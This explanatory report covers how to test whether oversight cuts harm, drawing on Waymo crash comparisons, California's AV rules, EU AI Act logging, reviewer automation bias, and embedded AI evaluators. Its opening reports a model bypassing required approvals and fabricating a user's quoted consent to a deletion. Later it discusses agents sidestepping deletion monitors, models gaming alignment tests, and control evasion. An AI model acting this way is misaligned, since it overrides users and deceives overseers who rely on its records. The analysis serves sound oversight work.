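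The best check is to compare test results with what the model does in real use. Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass required approvals. The company also monitors its staff's use of its models, where it found rare examples of the same behaviour. In one, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it invented a quotation in which the user gave it. This false record supports the audit's finding because the model produced it during real work.

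Anthropic found this kind of circumvention in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At that rate, ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 cases, and the figure counts only those the monitor caught. Employees at an AI company may also give the model different work than the general public does. The agreement between the tests and the monitoring is therefore reassuring about common situations, but less so about rare ones.

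Anthropic lists several gaps in its audit, including very long tasks, impossible tasks, several AI agents working together and conversations in languages other than English. It can fill some of these gaps with new scenarios, but realism is harder to achieve when the stakes are high. In one test, for example, a user tries to get a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic notes that such a request might make a model suspicious even if it were real. If so, the model's behaviour in the test would be a fair guide to its behaviour in a real emergency, but otherwise the test could be badly misleading. Anthropic cannot yet tell whether real emergencies would arouse suspicion, because it has no reliable source of transcripts from real situations with comparable stakes.

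## Driverless cars: from counting disengagements to counting crashes

AI laboratories can seldom check a model's test scores against the harm it does in use. This kind of check is easier for driverless cars, because a crash on a public road leaves evidence and miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Waymo carries passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and it publishes its mileage. Researchers can therefore compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, which they could not do for small trucking firms after the logging mandate. For years, though, California also collected counts of disengagements, which are much less useful.

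### Disengagement reports

A self-driving car being tested usually has a person in the driver's seat who can take over. A disengagement is a switch out of self-driving mode, whether the person or the system initiates it. Under the old rules, companies with a California testing permit had to report their disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year. Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate that looks like a measure of safety.

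The disengagement rate depended on what a company chose to count. The old wording, which appears in a draft of the new rules from California DMV (2026), covered cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. If a test driver took the wheel because a cyclist ahead looked unsteady, one company might decide that safety required this and report it, while another might call it a precaution and leave it out. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old requirement more broadly than that wording, as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

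Routes also affected disengagement rates. Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs help once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. The first company does half its driving downtown and has a disengagement about every 1,900 miles. The second does only 5% of its driving downtown and has one about every 10,300 miles. The second company's rate looks about five times better, even though its software is no safer.

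The worst problem was that companies had an incentive to discourage test drivers from taking over early. Early takeovers prevent crashes, but each one made the company's figures look worse. A company could improve its rate by fixing its software or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which is cheaper and more dangerous. The reports also covered only testing, not cars in commercial service.

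The DMV first proposed to expand the reports and make them monthly. Commenters objected that companies would have to report large numbers of routine events, and by December 2025 the department had dropped the reports, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The department concluded that they had not provided "meaningful safety insights".

### What California requires now

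The new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, took effect in stages. For cars with a test driver, companies report takeovers only when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. Takeovers made just out of caution therefore no longer count, although the company still has to judge whether a malfunction caused each takeover.

For cars in commercial service, the rules adopted by the California DMV require several kinds of report:

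- **Crashes.** Companies send the state the same reports that they send the federal government. If the federal government rescinds its requirement, California will keep the June 2025 version in force.
- **Miles.** Every quarter, companies report how far each car drove itself on public roads.
- **Immobilisations.** These are cases in which a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to move it. Companies report them quarterly.
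- **Traffic violations.** Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists hard braking among the new safety measures. The crash and mileage reports together give a crash rate. The other reports can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt, but they have weaknesses too. The number of police notices, for example, like the number of citations of truck drivers, depends on how often officers see a violation and decide to write it up.

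### The federal crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The rule, called the Standing General Order, applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting a crash just because the system handed control back right before impact. According to NHTSA, reportable crashes include those that kill someone, deploy an airbag, require a tow truck or cause a certain amount of property damage, and those in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

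The order originally covered almost any physical contact, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the reporting threshold for property damage, so a drop in reports after that date would not be evidence of safer driving.

NHTSA collected the reports mainly to find defects, and they are awkward to use for anything else. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used them to compare Waymo with human drivers. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. After they removed cases such as crashes on private property or with a human driving, 736 remained. They judged that a reasonable person would or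 might have reported only 159 of these to the police.

The order also does not require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo published enough mileage data for a comparison. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for a police report, but Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether that was a lot for the distance its cars had driven. As with New York's hiring audits, a company with bad results has good reason not to volunteer the figures. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA in a letter to make companies report their mileage every month for each location.

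### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo updates its comparison as new federal data come out. For crashes that injure someone, the method works as follows.

1. **Count Waymo's crashes.** Waymo takes them from its federal reports and includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car and whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was properly parked, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too.
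2. **Count the miles.** Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.
3. **Find the human rate.** Waymo uses police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same rate as those drivers, but would look twice as dangerous if Waymo counted crashes for the humans.
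4. **Match the places.** Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
5. **Add unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts for this, which means dividing the human rate by 0.68.
6. **Compare.** The human rate comes to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's to 0.67, so Waymo's is 82% lower.

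Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 183. The last column of the table gives a rough 95% interval calculated from Waymo's published counts. It accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate interval |
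|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the smaller IIHS sample, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A driverless car has less control over its distance from the car behind than from the car in front.

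#### The company analyses its own data

Waymo counts its own miles, writes its own crash reports and has an interest in the result. The law requires it to report the crashes, though, and it publishes a list of them that others can check against NHTSA's files. The mileage is harder to verify, but Waymo would have to have overstated it more than fivefold to account for the whole reduction in its crash rate. To produce the same reduction by hiding crashes, it would have to have concealed more than 800 in which someone was hurt, many of them known to other drivers, police or insurers.

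The IIHS study is a partial check. Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a crash was serious enough for a police report, and they discussed the remaining cases. They found 64 crashes that were serious enough in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% lower.

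This study still relied on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions written by the companies. Judging a crash from a short, often partly redacted description is also subjective. But the two methods rest on different assumptions and both show a large reduction, so a mistake in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

#### The human benchmark

The correction for unreported crashes uses a national estimate, which may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison doesn't use this correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

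The choice of place matters more. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in all five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore has the largest reduction, 90%, even though Waymo's rate there is no better than its average. Teoh and colleagues calculated a human injury rate of only 1.27 for San Francisco, using a wide urban area and without giving extra weight to the districts where Waymo drives or adding unreported crashes.

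Waymo's approach is better in principle, since its cars spend much of their time on busy city streets. But it makes a large part of the 90% figure for San Francisco depend on a statistical adjustment. Correcting IIHS's human-driver figure only for unreported crashes gives 1.87. Waymo's current rate is 64% lower than that, which is still a large advantage over human drivers, but smaller than 90%.

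Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Its cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. But empty cars cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

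The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for whether Waymo's cars are safer than the traffic they join, but a careful, sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore seem to account for little of the difference.

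### Too few miles to compare deaths

Deaths are the most important outcome but the hardest to compare, because human drivers cause so few per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show they are at least as safe as human drivers.

If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, then

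probability of no deaths in *n* miles = e^(−*rn*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, this probability must be no more than 5%. This happens when *rn* is about 3, so the distance needed is about 3/*r*. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer by a modest margin would take far more miles.

Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost that distance, but it hasn't necessarily passed the test. The calculation requires that nobody die in any crash, including those that other drivers cause. The national death rate also covers freeways and country roads, which account for little or none of the driving in Waymo's comparison.

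The IIHS data give a more local estimate. In Waymo's areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 3/*r* is only about 136 million miles. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles was weak evidence of a lower rate, because human drivers would have averaged 1.1 over that distance and would have had none about a third of the time.

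By the same estimate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, which it counts together with serious injuries. If the local estimate is roughly right, a record of no fatal crashes or only one would already be hard to attribute to chance, so Waymo should soon be able to publish deaths separately.

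The combined figure for deaths and serious injuries is encouraging but depends on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were also serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

Waymo also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, putting the software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people, but simulating crashes between human drivers cannot reveal new mistakes that human drivers would not make.

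### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The DMV said cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

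Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and the cars hit nothing, but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had already halted the company's freeway rides in California once that year.

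The 82% reduction covers only surface streets, so the ban does not contradict it. Waymo says it has driven too few miles on freeways for a separate comparison. Even if the figure had included freeways, the construction closure would not have changed it, because the cars did not crash.

An average over hundreds of millions of miles can also hide a dangerous fault that does cause crashes. Suppose a car wrongly enters a construction zone once every million miles and injures somebody one time in 20. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72 and lowering the reduction from 82% to 81%. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but a road worker in the zone would face a one-in-20 chance of an injury crash each time a car drove in.

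Human drivers also enter closures by mistake, but their mistakes are mostly independent. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake in the same place, which could be why three of them entered one closure. Such clusters also make crash totals less predictable than the intervals in the table suggest, since those are calculated as if each crash were independent.

The DMV closed the freeways to Waymo without waiting for crashes, using the power its April rules had given it to restrict where a company's cars may drive. Waymo's service continued on city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Crash counts will be of little use in deciding whether it has, because the cars cannot build up driverless freeway miles in California during the ban. The DMV could learn more by testing the revised software at many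 different construction closures, on a test track or with a driver ready to take over, and counting how often the car tries to enter.

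## What AI logs, monitors and conformance metrics need to record

California can calculate a crash rate for driverless cars because its new rules require companies to report miles as well as crashes. Most other AI systems have no comparable records of both use and harm. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires logs for a long list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, emergency triage and decisions about public benefits, but it is much more detailed about who must keep records than about what they should contain.

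### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For a benefits tool, the provider would typically be a software company and the deployer a city government.

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events should help people to spot risks and monitor how the system works.
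- **Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26).** The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.
- **Monitoring after sale (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.
- **Serious incidents (Article 73).** The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

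The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from camera footage. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. These fields help an inspector reconstruct a search, but they don't record whether the police then stopped the wrong person.

Article 72 comes closer to covering harm, but its stated purpose is to let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Article 73 covers only the most serious harms: deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It might not cover a family that loses its housing benefit for two months because a tool misread its income, and it never covers a mistake that a caseworker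 catches in time.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to delay them, largely because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. Nobody can therefore say yet how well the logs work.

The details of logging will come mostly from standards. In 2025 the international bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which Europe's standards organisations planned to adopt. Providers will not have to follow such a standard, but once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Most companies are therefore likely to record whatever fields the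 standard contains.

### A log for a benefits tool

Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications for housing benefit each month. A tool reads 860 of them and recommends whether to pay or refuse each one, and a caseworker then decides. The other 140 arrive on paper, and caseworkers handle them without the tool. The table shows what the city could record about one application.

| Field | Example | What it helps to show |
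|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:02:11 | The tool ran before the decision |
| System version | Model 4.2, February settings | Which system made the recommendation |
| Input | Income, rent, household size | What information the tool had |
| Output | Refuse | What the tool recommended |
| Review | Caseworker 17 agreed, 10:02:19 | A person confirmed the recommendation |
| Exposure | One of 860 scored applications; 140 unscored | How many people the tool could have affected |
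| Later result | Appeal succeeded on 9 October; seven months of rent arrears | Whether the decision was wrong and what it cost |
| Near miss | None | Whether someone caught a mistake in time |
| Work outside the log | Applicant phoned on 27 February to correct the income figure | What the tool and the log missed |

The fields from time through review prove that the city followed the procedure, but they would be the same if the decision had been right. Only the last three rows show that the tool used an outdated income figure, the caseworker did not notice and the applicant fell behind on rent.

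The version field has to cover the software around the model as well as the model itself. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out at a conference in October that this software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. If the city logs only "Model 4.2" and the vendor changes how the tool reads scanned payslips, the log will not show the cause of a later rise in errors.

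Exposure is simple to record but can easily be left out, because a log made for inspectors has one entry per decision and none for applications that bypassed the tool. The city also needs to know who the applicants were. If the tool starts to handle more self-employed people, whose incomes are harder to read, errors may rise even though the tool has not become worse.

The later result is the most valuable field and the hardest to fill. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. If the city wrongly refuses 50 people in a month and five of them appeal successfully, the log will show five errors. If a more confusing appeal form cut that number to two, the log would show two errors, even though the city had still wrongly refused 50 people. To estimate the true figure, the city has to pick some refusals at random and find out what happened to those people, including the ones who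 never complained.

Logs can also be deleted too soon. In the example, the appeal succeeded seven months after the decision. The AI Act alone would have allowed the city to delete the original entry after six months, which may be long enough for an inspector to check that the log exists but is too short to connect decisions with results that take a year to appear.

A near miss is a mistake that somebody corrects before it does damage, such as when a caseworker overrules the tool after finding the new income figure. Near misses are much more common than successful appeals, so a city can learn from them sooner. The log entry needs to record why the caseworker disagreed, since "wrong income" and "sympathetic case" call for different responses.

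Software can fill in every field on its own except the one for work done outside the logged channel. The phone call in the example might appear in a separate call record, in a caseworker's notebook or nowhere. A city could look for such gaps by interviewing a few caseworkers each month about recent decisions and comparing their accounts with the log.

A company whose AI agent writes and runs code needs a similar record. A typical conformance metric is how often the agent asks for approval before it deletes something. To learn about harm, the company would also need to record the number of tasks in which the agent could have deleted anything, the data users lost, the deletions a monitor blocked, and any changes made by programs that the agent started and the monitor did not track.

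### How reviewers can check every case and catch nothing

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an interdisciplinary framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), proposes judging such oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A log that marks every decision "human reviewed" does not show whether the review reduced either. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

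In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

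A radiologist had reviewed every scan, so a "human reviewed" field would have shown 100% throughout. The exact percentages may not apply to other work, and a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have built up trust, but real tools can do the same over thousands of correct recommendations.

Reviewers can also make things worse by overturning recommendations that were right. The net effect of review is

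change in wrong decisions = right recommendations overturned − wrong recommendations corrected

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers catch errors at rates close to those in the radiology experiment, but the rates at which they overturn correct recommendations are made up.

| Reviewer | "Human reviewed" | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Wrong decisions left |
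|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 20% of errors | 100% | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Catches 45%, overturns 1% of the rest | 100% | 45 | 9 | 64 |
| Catches 45%, overturns 5% of the rest | 100% | 45 | 45 | 100 |

The careful but overconfident reviewer in the last row does no better than the one who always clicks "agree". Correct recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones that mistakenly overruling a small share of them cancels the benefit of catching a good share of the wrong ones. A log that counts how often reviewers disagree would make the overconfident reviewer look the most diligent.

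Gaube and colleagues argue that reviewers need to understand when the system is failing and have the power to act. A caseworker with 60 files a day has little chance of either. But even the best reviewer of single cases will miss some failures. If a tool refuses slightly too many applications from one neighbourhood, each refusal can look reasonable alone, and only someone who studies hundreds of decisions together will see the pattern. The framework therefore separates real-time oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, which uses combined data to redesign or retrain the system.

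### A remedy for each kind of failure

#### False records

An outside certifier can confirm that the logging software records what it should. The AI Act does not require this for benefits tools, whose providers may assess their own compliance, much as makers of truck logging devices do. Certification cannot show whether a caseworker read the file before clicking, so the city also needs back-checks. Each month a second caseworker could re-decide 50 randomly chosen applications from the original documents, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first decision.

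The city can test the reviewers directly by placing a few applications with known errors in their queue and removing them before they affect anyone. Airports test security officers in a similar way, using X-ray machines that add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. If caseworkers approve 16 of 20 planted errors, they are catching about a fifth, regardless of what the review field shows.

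#### Displacement

The remedy is to measure each monitored behaviour alongside its most likely substitute. If the city requires caseworkers to spend longer on the tool's recommendations, they must take the time from other work, most likely the 140 paper applications. The city should therefore report the error rate and waiting time for those applications next to the review rate.

A rule about deletion might lead the coding agent to overwrite files instead, which also destroys the data. This would show up in a count of files lost by any means, but not in a count of unapproved deletions. A model's score for refusing dangerous requests likewise needs a second measure alongside it, such as how often the model refuses harmless ones. The substitute behavior is hard to predict, but people who do the work usually know the shortcuts, so it makes sense to ask them before choosing the paired measure.

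#### Weak links

Here the city needs to check periodically whether following the rule is still associated with less harm. Suppose it requires caseworkers to spend at least two minutes on each review. Once a year, it could compare the error rates of back-checked decisions after long and short reviews. If both are 9%, the rule is probably achieving little. The city has to compare similar applications, because caseworkers spend longer on difficult ones, which could hide a real benefit.

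This check is much harder for advanced AI models, because the harm that matters most has not happened. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. She points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing alignment benchmarks. An auditor could confirm that a company reported its score honestly without learning anything about the risk.

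### What better records cost

If deciding an application again takes 40 minutes, back-checking 50 a month takes about 33 hours of staff time. The first month's checks also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the second caseworker finds five wrong decisions among the 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. After a year, with 60 wrong among 600, the range would narrow to roughly 8% to 13%. A small city might do better to pool its checks with other cities that use the same tool.

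The more useful the log is, the more it intrudes on privacy. A record of income, family circumstances, later debts and phone calls, kept for years, reveals far more about a person than a record of a click and its time. The city could limit this by keeping full records only for the random sample and replacing names with codes, but someone would still have to hold the key to those codes to link each decision to its result.

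AI companies have tried to let outsiders learn from usage records without exposing users. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers worked from combined results, which Anthropic later released as 2,077 rows of data, and never received the conversations or any user identifiers. This protects users well, but the researchers could not open random conversations to check that the automated summaries were correct. The samples also left out business customers' conversations, so they would not cover a tool like the city's.

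New measures can also be gamed. Caseworkers may learn to spot the planted errors, just as AI models learn to recognise tests. A minimum review time encourages people to open a file and wait. Near-miss reports are especially easy to distort, because managers will soon receive fewer if they treat each one as a failure, and will receive trivial ones if they reward them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests not attaching strong rewards or penalties to such measures, and using the measures mainly to learn where the system goes wrong.

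Under Article 73, the deadline for reporting a serious incident starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it, so a company that never follows up on its decisions will have less to report than one that does. A rise in reports in the first years of the Act could therefore be a sign that more companies are following up.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can check a leading AI company's safety records only if the company gives them access to unreleased models, training data and staff. Checking a benefits decision, by contrast, takes only the applicant's documents and a copy of the rules. After AI models broke into outside systems in summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside checkers access.

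#### Access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and EconoTimes reports that they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though METR is there by invitation and lacks the examiners' legal powers.

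OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
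- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

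The METR and Transluce projects essentially check OpenAI's own monitors and conformance metrics. Transluce will have the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve each staff member on the project.

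Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Those conversations and messages are the AI company's equivalent of work outside the logged channel. Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

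Apollo has said that the restrictions could leave it unable to determine whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to commission, but that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

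#### Who can redact or delay

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. According to Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), these categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

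An early test came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

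METR used its position to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside reader of Anthropic's report could hardly have reached that view without the private data.

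OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. OpenAI says it can request redactions of confidential information and a delay before publication. Apollo says the company cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

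Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This leaves a considerable gap in what the public learns, because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Transluce's full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the managers will read them.

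#### Who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it got free access to Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Transluce is likewise taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, equipment and workspace. Both arrangements remove the most obvious reason to flatter the company, but the evaluators still depend on it because OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to invite them back.

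Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will test its models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

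The AI arrangements do not yet fully include any of the main features of Gujarat's audit reform: the central fund, the lottery and the back-checks. A government could create the fund fairly easily, but a lottery would need more evaluators with the right skills than now exist, and back-checks would need a second team to repeat the work with the same access as the first. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

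## How to test whether AI oversight reduces harm

To find out whether oversight prevents harm, somebody has to compare what happens with it and without it. Honest records and independent evaluators make oversight easier to judge, but they can't replace that comparison. AI companies are well placed to make it because they can switch a monitor on for some users and not others, and many handle enough work to count fairly rare incidents.

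### A test in five steps

Suppose the AI agent in the earlier example, which writes and runs code, sometimes deletes files that users wanted to keep. The company builds a monitor that blocks each deletion until the user approves it. Every deletion in the log will then have a user's approval. To find out whether users lose less data, the company could run the following test.

1. **Name the harm and the exposure beforehand.** The harm here is the permanent loss of a file the user wanted, by whatever means. The exposure is the number of sessions in which the agent could change files. A company that picks its measures after seeing the results can choose the most flattering one. In Ontario, for example, defenders of the surgical checklist could have pointed to the one type of complication that became significantly less common.

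2. **List the behaviours most likely to get worse.** The agent may overwrite files instead of deleting them. Users may approve requests without reading them, or move risky work to a tool that has no monitor. The company should track all of these with and without the monitor.

3. **Introduce the monitor by lottery.** If every customer is to have it eventually, the company can draw lots for the order and add a tenth of its customers each month, using those still waiting as the comparison group. Chance then decides who gets the monitor first, so the company does not need the parallel-trends assumption behind the difference-in-differences studies of trucking. It should keep customers in the group the lottery gave them even if they turn the monitor off, because the customers who do so may be the careless ones.

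4. **Measure harm from a source that the overseen party does not control.** The agent's own log will omit any loss the agent did not notice. Complaints are not ideal either, because a user who has just approved a deletion may be too embarrassed to complain. A better source is a set of automatic snapshots of users' files, combined with a survey that asks a random sample of users which missing files they had wanted. If a regulator is overseeing the company itself, someone outside the company should collect this data.

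5. **Decide in advance which result would end or change the monitor.** Otherwise the company can defend the monitor whatever happens. If losses fall, the monitor works, and if they rise, the company needs more monitoring.

### How many incidents the test needs

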